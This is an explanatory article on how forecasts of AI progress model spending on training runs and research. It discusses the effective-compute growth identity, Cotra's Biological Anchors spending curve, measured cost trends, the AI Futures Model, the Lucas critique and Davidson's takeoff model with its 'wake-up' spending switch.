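# Modelling investment in AI training runs and research, and what forecasts lose by leaving it out

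## How money becomes AI progress

Models of AI investment describe how much companies and governments spend on building AI systems and how that spending makes the systems more capable. Forecasters need these models because AI has improved largely through bigger budgets, which let developers buy more computer chips, run them for longer and pay researchers to use them better. Any forecast of AI progress therefore includes an assumption about future spending, whether or not the forecaster discusses it. Often the forecaster just assumes that spending rises by a given amount each year, without explaining why anyone would fund the next increase.

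Leaving investment out of forecasts becomes harder to justify as spending grows. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute (computing resources) in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. That is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Two more years of tripling would bring one company's spending to $450 billion a year. Someone may pay that much, but a forecast that relies on it needs a reason to expect it.

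### What the money buys

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. A training run is the computation that produces one AI model, and its size in FLOP is the usual measure of how much effort the model took. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

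Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses the Nvidia H100 chip as its benchmark. An H100 costs about $30,000 and can perform some 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year of non-stop use. At that speed, training Grok 4 would take nearly 17,000 H100s running for a year. A real run needs several times as many because chips in a large cluster reach only a fraction of their top speed. The developer also pays for networking, cooling, power and staff.

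AI developers spend less on the final training runs of released models than on the computation that comes before them. They test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. This research computation is usually called experiment compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two kinds of spending at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to final runs. The proportions were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their computing bills when they went public in January 2026. These percentages are rough. The listing documents give only totals, so Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from FLOP counts, assumed rental prices and assumed rates of chip use.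 Even if the final runs cost twice as much as estimated, they would remain a minority of the spending at all three companies.

A company's total budget is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI notes in an analysis of GPT-5 that OpenAI had scaled up training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, and that GPT-5 broke this pattern while data centre construction continued.

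A raw count of FLOP also misses gains from better algorithms, which get more out of each FLOP. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method reaches the old performance with half the FLOP, each FLOP now counts double. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the measure is crude. Epoch AI concedes in *GATE* that the measure reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, ignores the supply and quality of data, and cannot show an improvement that helps large runs more than small ones.

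### The growth identity

Tom Davidson built his *Takeoff speeds report*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, around that arithmetic. The effective compute in the largest training run is a product of three things:

effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(spending) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

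The sum is exact only for continuous growth rates, meaning the g in e^(gt). A quantity growing at a continuous rate of 40% is e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 times as large after a year, which is an annual increase of 49%. Annual percentage increases cannot be added in this way. If three quantities each grow by 32% in a year, their product grows by about 130%, while adding the percentages gives only 96%.

Davidson's example uses rates from an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who treated spending as a fixed curve. Each of the three terms starts out doubling every two and a half years, a continuous rate of 28%, so effective compute grows at 28 + 28 + 28 = 84%. One order of magnitude, a factor of ten, corresponds to 230 percentage points of continuous growth. At 84% a year, effective compute gains 0.36 orders of magnitude annually and takes 11 years to gain four. If spending growth falls to 3%, roughly the pace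 of the economy, and the other two terms keep their rates, the sum drops to 59% and the same gain takes a little over 15 years.

Spending has lately grown much faster than Cotra's curve. The table converts recent estimates into continuous rates. The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and the third from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The last row is their product.

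| Term | Multiple per year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5 | 125% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.49 | 40% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2 to 6 | 69% to 179% |
| Effective compute | 10 to 31 | 234% to 344% |

The first two rows multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports. This is a loose check because the compute trend begins in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Some forecasters rearrange the identity to infer spending. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides fivefold compute growth by 1.4-fold hardware growth and gets investment growth of 3.57 times a year. Any error in the hardware figure then carries over into the investment estimate.

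The algorithmic row is the least certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about threefold a year by a different method, tracking the cost of using openly released models and removing the effect of falling hardware prices. That figure describes the cost of running models, which may not change at the same rate as the cost of training them. Tadepalli (2026) finds in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

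Even with that uncertainty, spending accounts for between a third and a half of recent growth in effective compute, and about three quarters of the growth in raw FLOP. If spending grew by only 3% a year and the other rows stayed the same, effective compute would take 8.2 years to grow by four orders of magnitude instead of 3.9 at the low end of the range for algorithmic progress, and 4.1 years instead of 2.7 at the high end.

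### The other two terms cost money too

The weak step in all of these calculations is holding the other rows fixed, because spending changes them too. FLOP per dollar rises because chip companies pay engineers to design better chips and factories. Algorithms improve because AI developers pay researchers and give them computers to experiment on. Much of the spending on experiment compute in Denain and Wu's figures goes toward better algorithms, the third term of the identity.

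The standard way to model this comes from growth economics, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research effort drives technical progress while each further advance takes more effort than the last. Epoch AI uses one such equation for chips in *GATE* and another for algorithms. With A for the level of the technology and R for the yearly spending on research into it, both have the form

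growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−φ)

In words, a technology improves faster when people spend more on research, and more slowly the further it has already come. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ, which usually lies between 0 and 1, allows for duplication: two teams working in parallel will make some of the same discoveries, so doubling the money less than doubles the pace. Economists call this stepping on toes. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (A negative φ would mean the opposite, with earlier discoveries making later ones easier.)

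Suppose research spending stays flat. With φ positive, A keeps rising, the factor A^(−φ) keeps shrinking, and growth slows towards zero. To hold the growth of A steady, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^φ, which gives

g(A) = (λ/φ) × g(R)

Steady progress in chips or algorithms requires research budgets that grow every year. A forecaster who extends a past trend in FLOP per dollar assumes that these budgets will keep growing, usually without saying so.

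Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research came with about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software the return was about 1.25 doublings, which he considers uncertain because the records of both software progress and software spending are poor. In the example with three rates of 28%, these returns mean that cumulative spending must grow 5.6% a year on hardware research and 22.4% a year on algorithm research to keep both technologies improving at 28%. If annual research budgets slow to 3% growth along with spending on training runs, both technologies improve more slowly, and four orders of magnitude take about 25 years. The earlier answer of 15 years assumed that only spending on training runs slowed. Investors who lose interest in larger training runs might well keep funding chip research, because it has other customers, but they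 seem less likely to keep funding algorithm research for AI.

Extra money also works with a delay, particularly in hardware. In Davidson's fit, hardware progress depends on cumulative research spending, which has built up over decades, so a few years of larger budgets barely change it. If growth in annual hardware research spending jumped from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to reach 10% growth. Davidson calculates this because his forecast includes a switch to faster spending growth once AI's value is recognised. Better chips also have to be bought before they have any effect, whereas a better algorithm, as Epoch AI points out in *GATE*, raises the output of every chip already installed.

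Some direct evidence suggests that algorithm research is becoming more expensive. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) traces the hardware that researchers used to develop past innovations, excluding those that needed negligible computation. The computing capacity used to develop an innovation grew 2.14-fold a year (95% interval 1.44 to 2.76), while hardware performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, so developers spent more on hardware for each innovation.

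Research could become less dependent on money if AI systems do it, because R can then grow without a growing payroll. Tadepalli examines the extreme case, in which the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed and all further progress comes from algorithms. Progress then accelerates only if two returns both exceed one. Doubling cumulative research must more than double the amount of AI research labour that the existing chips supply, and AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they do not become a bottleneck. The estimate for the first return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and for the second it is 3.45. Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations across the uncertainty, so the odds that algorithmic progress could accelerate without a larger budget are about even. That estimate may be too high, because Tadepalli leaves out the possibility that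 a shortage of compute for experiments slows the research.

### Who decides the spending

The models described so far explain the effects of investment, but most do not explain what determines it. Investment is exogenous when a model takes it as given, and endogenous when the model derives it from investors' aims, beliefs and constraints. Epoch AI's forecast of how many large models developers will train treats investment as exogenous. It takes investment in the largest training run as an input, with conservative, median and aggressive versions.

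A model can be endogenous in one part and exogenous in another, which makes the labels somewhat confusing. In Davidson's model, research spending improves chips and algorithms, so the technology is endogenous, but the growth of that spending is mostly assumed. Davidson says the money might come from reinvested revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, but that he models neither in detail and roughly guesses the overall rate of growth. "Semi-endogenous" refers only to how research produces technology, not to why anyone funds the research.

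To make investment endogenous, a modeller needs a rule for how much an investor spends. Nearly all modellers start by assuming that an investor keeps adding money as long as the next dollar is expected to return more than a dollar, after allowing for risk and delay. If V(M) is the expected value today of what spending M will earn, the investor stops at the M where V′(M) = 1, which means the last dollar just returns its cost.

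A firm that maximizes profit may stop well short of the largest training run that would make money. In an invented example, a run costing M million dollars earns 20√M million. At $100 million it earns $200 million, and one more dollar of spending would earn back only one dollar, so the firm stops there with a profit of $100 million. A $225 million run would also be profitable, earning $300 million, but the last dollar spent on it would return only 67 cents. If AI becomes twice as valuable to customers, so that a run earns 40√M million, the best size rises to $400 million, four times as much. When returns diminish this slowly, a modest change in what investors believe AI is worth produces a large change in what they spend.

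Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, apply the rule to a firm with a monopoly on a chatbot. The firm chooses the size of its model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it sells. Larger models attract more demand, but they cost more to train and run. The firm sells tokens until the revenue from one more equals the cost of computing it, and it enlarges the model until a further increase in size would add as much to costs as to revenue. Hao and Merrill take the efficiency of hardware and training methods as given and derive the firm's spending.

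With an exogenous spending curve, a forecaster can raise FLOP per dollar and leave spending unchanged. In Hao and Merrill's model, the firm adjusts its spending in response, so better hardware can raise or lower the first term of the growth identity. While computation is what limits the firm, cheaper chips make a larger run worthwhile and spending on training rises. If the firm has run out of data, it gains nothing from a larger model, so cheaper chips reduce its spending.

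The amount invested also depends on who is investing. In *GATE*, a planner invests on behalf of the whole economy, weighing chips and research against other capital and current consumption, and counts every benefit of automation, whoever receives it. The firm in Hao and Merrill's model counts only what its customers pay. Both investors follow the last-dollar rule, but they could choose very different budgets even with identical technology.

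## Forecasts that take spending as a fixed curve

Most long-range forecasts of AI treat investment as an input set outside the model. The forecaster assumes how much the most expensive training run will cost in each future year, works out how much computation that money will buy, and finds the first year in which that is enough to train the AI being forecast.

The best-known forecast of this type is *Biological Anchors*, a report Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. It estimates when transformative AI might be developed, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's guide to the framework divides the problem into two parts. The first is how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, which Cotra estimated from biological comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. The second is how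 likely it is that anyone could afford that much computation in a given year, which depends on the three terms of the growth identity, including spending.

### Cotra's spending curve

Cotra expected the largest run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million a year later and $1 billion in 2025. After 2025, she assumed that spending would double every two years, that its growth would slow as it approached 1% of US GDP, and that it would then grow with the economy at 3% a year. The doubling time of two and a half years in Davidson's example appears to be the single number Cotra used to account for that slowdown.

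*Biological Anchors* gives a reason for each of these choices, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a 2023 commentary, reviews them. Cotra chose $1 billion on the assumption that developers can already see the reward for building a transformative model. She also argued that unreleased proprietary models probably cost two to eight times as much as public ones, so the public record understated companies' spending. She based the two-year doubling on estimates of what a company would pay for a whole AI project and what share of that would go to computation for the final run. The ceiling came from national megaprojects, chiefly the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. *Manhattan Project*, an entry in a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the bomb project's peak at about 0.5% of US GDP, half the share Cotra allowed for a single training run. Once spending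 reaches a fixed share of GDP, it can grow only as fast as GDP, so she set its later growth at 3%, her estimate of long-run growth in the largest national economy.

This forecast depends heavily on its spending ceiling of 1% of US GDP. If spending doubled every two years without slowing, it would rise from $1 billion to the ceiling, at roughly $440 billion, in about 2042, a gain of 2.6 orders of magnitude. Spending adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute before it reaches the ceiling and 0.013 a year afterwards, so nearly all later progress has to come from cheaper computation and better algorithms.

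*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* objects that several of these reasons describe the most that anyone might spend, while Cotra needed a middle estimate. Governments may never get involved on the scale of Apollo, and a company could spend 1% of GDP on one run only if wealth became very concentrated. The commentary's own estimates are $650 million for 2025 and a doubling time of three years. But the ceiling is arguably too low, because a multinational company sells to the whole world. Gross world product is roughly four times US GDP, which would leave room for two more doublings, or four more years of growth at Cotra's rate.

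In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, even though she had become a little less confident that anyone would pay for a $1 billion training run by 2025. Her spending forecast therefore can't explain the earlier date. According to Astral Codex Ten, she changed the date partly because she came to believe, based on Davidson's model, that AI would speed up AI research.

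Cotra's spending curve has held up fairly well so far. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Both were close on the growth of spending and of FLOP per dollar, but both underestimated growth in algorithmic efficiency, putting it at 1.3-fold a year against Epoch AI's threefold. The comparison tests only the easy part of Cotra's spending curve, though, because she had spending more than double every year up to 2025, much as it had been doing, and grow more slowly only after that.

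Cotra's forecast for the size of the largest run was also about right, possibly by luck. At the 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in the model's standard settings, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. But *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* extrapolates Epoch AI's chip data to almost 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025. Real runs get much less than that per dollar, because the extrapolation assumes chips running at full speed, but the gap between the two figures is wide enough to suggest that a run of this size cost less than $1 billion. If so, Cotra's errors on price and spending partly cancelled out.

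### The measured trend and where it leads

Cotra had little data on costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, 2024) estimated the cost of 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. They priced the chips, servers and networking, assumed that this hardware loses 28% of its value each year as better hardware appears, and counted the value lost during a run, plus electricity, as the cost of that run. By this measure, the cost of a frontier run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cloud rental prices give about twice the cost per model but almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost the researchers had to estimate, raises growth to about threefold a year.

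The most expensive model in the data is OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from there and got about $1 billion for the start of 2027. The table extends this calculation to 2030 and adds two other curves, Cotra's and one that uses the 3.5-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's 2026 trend data.

| Curve | Growth per year | Largest run, start of 2027 | Largest run, start of 2030 |
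|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, from $1 billion in 2025 | 1.4-fold | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Measured trend, low end | 2.0-fold | $0.6 billion | $4 billion |
| Measured trend, central estimate | 2.4-fold | $1.1 billion | $15 billion |
| Measured trend, high end | 2.9-fold | $2.3 billion | $56 billion |
| Epoch AI's 2026 rate | 3.5-fold | $4.7 billion | $200 billion |

The range for 2027 is already wide, and by 2030 the highest figure is about 45 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from compounding. The central trend starts at about $190 million in 2025, well below Cotra's curve, and overtakes it in early 2028.

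Fortune (2024) published an Epoch AI projection whose median reaches $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, described it as "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Growing from $40 million to $140 billion by the end of 2030 requires about 2.85-fold growth a year, which is within the interval that Cottier and colleagues give, even though $140 billion is far above $15 billion. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, found growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1-fold, in data from 2009 to July 2022. It also examined when a run would cost more than $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021 and so matches Cotra's ceiling. Starting from GPT-4, costs would reach that level in late 2030 with 3.1-fold annual growth, or in early 2033 with 2.4-fold growth.

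"Spending" in these curves covers only the hardware's loss in value during one training run, plus energy, which came to $40 million for GPT-4. Buying that hardware cost about $800 million, and Cottier and colleagues find that purchase costs have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the hardware for the largest run would cost some $400 billion by the start of 2030. Investors have to raise the full purchase price, so they may be unable to fund the hardware even if the cost per run looks affordable. The curves also leave out salaries. When Cottier and colleagues counted the whole development cost of four models, including experiments, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of it, with their equity included.

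### The AI Futures Model

Much more elaborate forecasts can also use a fixed curve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has updated it during 2026. The original version forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

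The forecasters set the amount of compute and the number of human researchers for each year, with growth in both slowing later. The model then calculates how fast algorithms improve and when AI reaches each milestone. It starts from time horizons, the research organisation METR's measure of the longest coding tasks AI can do, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. The forecasters convert the trend in time horizons over calendar time into a trend over effective compute, and extend it to find the effective compute at which the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The model also estimates what share of coding AI can do at each level of effective compute and adds this AI labour to the human labour, so research speeds up as effective compute approaches the level required.

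The conversion from time to compute explains why the assumed slowdown matters. Suppose, as a simplification, that horizons have doubled every four months while effective compute grew tenfold a year. Each doubling then took a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute. If an Automated Coder needs ten more doublings, the calendar trend puts it 3.3 years away. But if effective compute grows by only half an order of magnitude a year from now on, the same ten doublings take 6.7 years. Like the GDP ceiling in Cotra's forecast, the slowdown stands in for whatever eventually makes investors stop increasing their budgets, without a theory of when that happens.

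The split of a company's chips between experiments, training and running AI is also an assumption. The developers considered having the model find the best split but had difficulty defining "best". A company that only wanted the strongest possible model at the end of the year would put all its chips into experiments until some date and then switch them all to training, which is not much like how a real company works. The developers expected the split to affect the results less than other choices, and kept it as an assumption.

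*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems design experiments by comparing the computation they need with what human experts need for the same result. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model and left investment unchanged, the median date for superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. They call the substitution naive, and it also assumes that the recent trend in their measure continues. If AI were improving fast enough to bring superintelligence forward by a year and a half, investors would presumably notice, and some of them would offer more money. The model leaves out this response because it takes investment as a fixed input.

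### Why forecasters keep using fixed curves

A spending curve needs only a few numbers, such as a starting level, a growth rate and possibly a ceiling. Readers who disagree with one can change it and see how the forecast changes. When Crox replaced the inputs in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030, and it was easy to see that algorithms accounted for most of the change. A model that includes a theory of the firm is harder to check in this way, because one wrong assumption about profits can affect all of its results.

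Extending a trend has also worked better than expert judgment, at least in one comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' median prediction for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2024 was $35 million. As *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* points out, GPT-4 had already passed that in 2022, although nobody outside OpenAI could have known its cost then. Cotra's older extrapolation was much closer. The tournament's forecasters also expected spending to double only about every eight years after 2024, which suggests they thought developers would soon have little incentive to pay more.

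The case for a fixed curve is strong over a year or two, because companies have already committed much of the money. A forecaster can predict roughly what OpenAI will spend on compute in 2026 without modelling how it decides what to spend. A ten-year curve, however, assumes the outcome of decisions that nobody has made yet.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had this argument about their own forecasts in the 1970s. Early that decade, governments predicted the effects of new policies using large statistical models, built from relationships that economists had estimated from past data, such as the one between taxes and business investment. In a 1976 paper, the economist Robert Lucas objected that these relationships result from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policies people expect. A new policy changes those decisions, so the old relationship may no longer hold when the government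 uses it to predict the policy's effects.

One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for buying equipment. Firms that expect the credit to end soon will rush to buy, while those that expect it to be permanent can buy when it suits them. An estimate of how the credit affects investment made under one of these expectations will be wrong under the other, however well it fits the data.

The same thing can happen to a trend in training costs. The invented firm from earlier earns a√M million dollars from a run that costs M million, where a reflects how much customers value AI. Its most profitable budget is a²/4 million dollars. If a grows by 55% a year, the budget grows by 1.55² ≈ 2.4 times a year, the same as the measured trend, and a forecaster who plots it on a logarithmic scale gets a straight line. Suppose that competitors then arrive and the firm can charge only half as much, which halves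 a. Its best budget falls to a quarter, where the line was about a year and seven months earlier. If a also grows by only 20% a year from then on, because the firm has already won its most profitable customers, the budget grows 1.44-fold a year. The forecaster could not have predicted this from the earlier budgets alone, because they don't show why the firm chose them.

Chip prices cause a similar problem, as in Hao and Merrill's model. AI chips account for 44% of the average cost of a run in Cottier and colleagues' data. If chip makers halved their prices, the same run would cost 22% less. Fixing the spending curve means assuming that the developer would spend the whole saving on a bigger run.

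Government policy could move spending far off the trend in either direction. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a US national project could reach a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, a size the existing trend would reach around 2030. The project would cost a smaller share of GDP each year than NASA did during Apollo. Putting the country's existing chips under one organisation would alone bring the date forward by about a year. A trend fitted to private companies' budgets can't predict whether a government will do this.

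Lucas's argument is consistent with the trend in training costs, which could continue for years if prices, competition and policy keep changing as they have since 2016. But the curve is an unreliable guide to what would happen under a subsidy, an export ban or a collapse in AI revenue, because that depends on how investors would react. Modelling those reactions helps only if the model's own constants stay the same when circumstances change, and investors' beliefs about what AI is worth may well not.

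## A switch to faster spending once AI's value is recognised

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which he built for his *Takeoff speeds report*, includes a single switch from one set of spending growth rates to a faster set. The switch happens when governments, militaries and large technology companies see how much AI could be worth. Davidson calls this point "wake-up".

Davidson expects the switch because investment in AI looked tiny compared with what he thought AI could earn. He believes AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, and probably hundreds of trillions, before it can do everything a person can. When he was writing, the market for AI chips was worth about $20 billion a year and the whole semiconductor industry took in $550 billion. He argues that governments and investors already knew AI mattered but were acting as if it mattered much less than it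 does.

### How the model works

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model calculates three outputs at each time step: goods and services, chip research and software research. Each depends on capital, human labour and the work of AI systems. These outputs then determine how much capital and effective compute the world has in the next step, and how many tasks AI can do.

Davidson treats all cognitive work as a collection of tasks and weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. He counts AI as able to do a task if businesses could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year. Harder tasks need a bigger training run. In his central case, AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and AI that can do 20% of them takes 10³² FLOP. The ratio of these two requirements, here 10,000, is the effective FLOP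 gap.

AI's value counts as recognised once AI can do 6% of the tasks, even if businesses have not adopted it yet. Davidson puts the world's yearly pay at around $50 trillion, so AI at that threshold could take over roughly $3 trillion of work a year.

Spending on the largest run is a product of three quantities:

spending on the largest run = gross world product × share of it spent on computation × share of that computation used in the largest run

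(The full version also keeps a stock of chips from earlier years, which the run can use.) Gross world product starts out growing at 3% a year and speeds up as AI takes over work, so spending responds to AI's success to that extent. The growth rates of the two shares and of human research effort are assumptions, and they change when AI's value is recognised. The table gives them as continuous rates.

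| Input | Before recognition | After recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | about 20% | 22% |
| Largest run's share of world compute | about 55% until 2030, then 0% | 75% |
| Chip research | 7% | 17% |
| Software research | 20% | 25% |

The first two "before" rates are inferences from Davidson's projections. He expected spending on graphics chips to grow fivefold from 2022 to 2030, and the cost of the largest run to grow 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion. The run's share of the world's computation would therefore grow 80-fold in eight years. After 2030 the model holds that share constant until AI's value is recognised. The 7% for chip research is the model's setting for growth in the number of people doing it, while the report's text gives 4% or 5% for growth in research spending.

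Once AI's value is recognised, most of the immediate acceleration comes from putting a larger share of the world's chips into one run. Growth in spending on the largest run rises to 97%, from about 75% if recognition comes before 2030 or about 20% if it comes later. Recognition adds only five percentage points to the growth of software research and hardly affects chip production.

These rates matter most while AI still does a small part of the work. Davidson calculates that AI's contribution to research overtakes the growth in human effort once AI can do about 25% of tasks. For chip production, the threshold is about 45%. Both thresholds would be somewhat higher if the tasks left to people slowed progress on the rest.

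### How fast the world could make more chips

The 22% for chip production is Davidson's estimate of how fast the industry could expand if it tried as hard as it could. Nobody has seen the industry make that effort, so he looked for comparable cases.

| Comparison | Growth rate | Range Davidson drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue, 2012 to 2020 | 6%, rising to 18% in the last two years | 5% to 20% |
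| Revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, 2011 to 2021 | 14%, rising to 29% in the last two years | 15% to 30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20% to 45% | 20% to 30% |
| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the time one takes to build | 14% to 35% | 10% to 25% |

He gave the first row the least weight, because customers limited that industry's growth more than capacity did. He then averaged the midpoints of the other three ranges, 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, to get 22%. He would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%.

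None of the three comparisons is very close. TSMC could grow by taking customers and engineers from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do. TSMC's workforce grew by only 8% a year, and Davidson doubts that output could grow at 30% for long without faster hiring. Wartime governments got much of their munitions growth by refitting existing factories, but nobody can refit a car plant to make advanced chips. The last row gives a hypothetical growth rate, which assumes that each existing factory can supply the expertise to build one more. Davidson himself considers that assumption aggressive. But a rich enough buyer might pay for several factories at once, and build time alone doesn't rule that out.

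Davidson calls his numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He chose each range by judgment, and the 22% looks more precise because it is an average.

### Room for a larger share

A developer can also make a training run bigger without any new chips, by using more of the existing ones. The smaller the share of chips the largest run uses at first, the more it can grow this way.

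Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, spent about ten hours estimating the world's computing capacity for Davidson. He put it at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year for separate graphics chips, or 2 × 10²⁹ if phones and other ordinary devices are included. Davidson thinks these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. He takes 10% of the world's yearly capacity as a realistic maximum for one run, for example by using 30% of all chips for four months. This gives a maximum of between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Google's PaLM, the largest public run as of July 2022.

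The room shrinks when the largest run grows faster than the world's stock of chips. Davidson expected this to remove about two orders of magnitude by 2030, so he assumed between one and three would be left when AI can do 20% of tasks, though his summary of the same estimate says one to four. xAI's Grok 4 took about 250 times as much computation to train as PaLM did in 2022, so developers have already used up some of the room unless the world's computing capacity has also grown 250-fold since then.

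He is less sure how quickly a developer could fill it. Between 2012 and 2018, training compute grew at about 210% a year. Davidson subtracts 30% for cheaper computation and 30% for growth in chip spending, which leaves 150% for the run's rising share. He expects growth to slow because spreading one run over many more chips is a hard engineering problem, and factories need time to switch to AI chips. He calculates 110%, or a tenfold increase every two years, but uses 75% in his summary and final figures without explaining the difference. He can imagine anything from 55% to 450%.

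If spending grows at 75% a year, one order of magnitude of room for growth lasts about three years, and three last about nine. After that, spending on the largest run can grow only as fast as chip production. If FLOP per dollar grows at 25% a year and algorithmic efficiency at 31%, then, ignoring AI's own contribution to research, effective compute takes about nine years to grow by four orders of magnitude with one order of room, but six with two.

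A sudden jump is possible if there is still a lot of room to increase spending on training runs. Davidson imagines one company or government buying most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and training a model on 100 times as much computation as any before it. If AI were already close to doing most cognitive work, that single run could close nearly all of the remaining gap. The surest way to prevent this is to scale up early, while AI is still weak, so that little room remains later. Davidson doesn't recommend it, partly because larger runs now could make people recognise AI's value sooner and leave less time for safety research.

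### How fast research could grow

For chip research, Davidson looked at how fast US research grew after 1945. Defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, civilian research at 17% from 1950 to 1966, and space research at 36% from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. More recently, research spending grew at 17% a year at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and at 19% at Nvidia, but at only 4% to 5% at TSMC. Most other research fields have grown at 2% to 10% a year. The number of papers about covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020, which made Davidson more confident that scientists will change fields when they have a strong reason to.

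He settled on 17%, and would be surprised by less than 8% or more than 35%. The cold war comparison seems the most useful, because a government decided that a technology mattered and paid for it. But those budgets grew with public money, while ASML and Nvidia were responding to customers, so the two companies are better evidence of what firms do when sales are good.

The model may underestimate research spending in the first few years after AI's value is recognised, because recognition raises the growth rate of spending without causing an immediate jump in its level. Chip research cost about $70 billion a year, so a year after recognition the world would be spending only about $8 billion more on it than it otherwise would. Davidson worries about this too, and points out that anyone planning to spend $1 trillion on a training run would gain by spending $500 billion on research that doubled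 FLOP per dollar. A sudden jump in research budgets would shorten the long delay before chips start improving faster.

The software estimate rests on less evidence. Davidson started from the economist Tamay Besiroglu's counts of people publishing in three areas of machine learning. After adjustments for pay and inflation, research effort between 2012 and 2020 grew at 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in the study of graphs (networks of linked data). He suspected all three were too high and used the lowest. He then chose 25% for the period after recognition because the field was small and already growing fast. At his estimated return of 1.25, the extra five percentage points of research growth eventually add about six percentage points to the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

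In the model, existing chips also move into research. Once AI's value is recognised, the share of the world's computation used to run AI systems for software research rises very quickly to about 10%. That could matter more than the extra hiring, because those systems can start work as soon as they are capable of the tasks.

### Where the growth stops

Davidson gives two different ceilings for the world's spending on computation. He states the limit as 10% of gross world product, about $10 trillion a year, but then asks "Why 30%?" He starts from the 60% of world output that he says goes to wages. If AI does the work of human brains, the world might spend a similar share on the chips that run it. He cuts this to 10% because running AI has other costs and AI labour may end up cheaper than human labour.

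The 30% ceiling appears to be left over from an earlier draft, but other parts of the report still depend on it. With a tenth of computation going to the largest run, a 30% ceiling lets one run cost 3% of gross world product, the figure Davidson quotes. A 10% ceiling allows only 1%, or about $1 trillion. That is still four times Cotra's limit, which comes to about 0.25% of gross world product.

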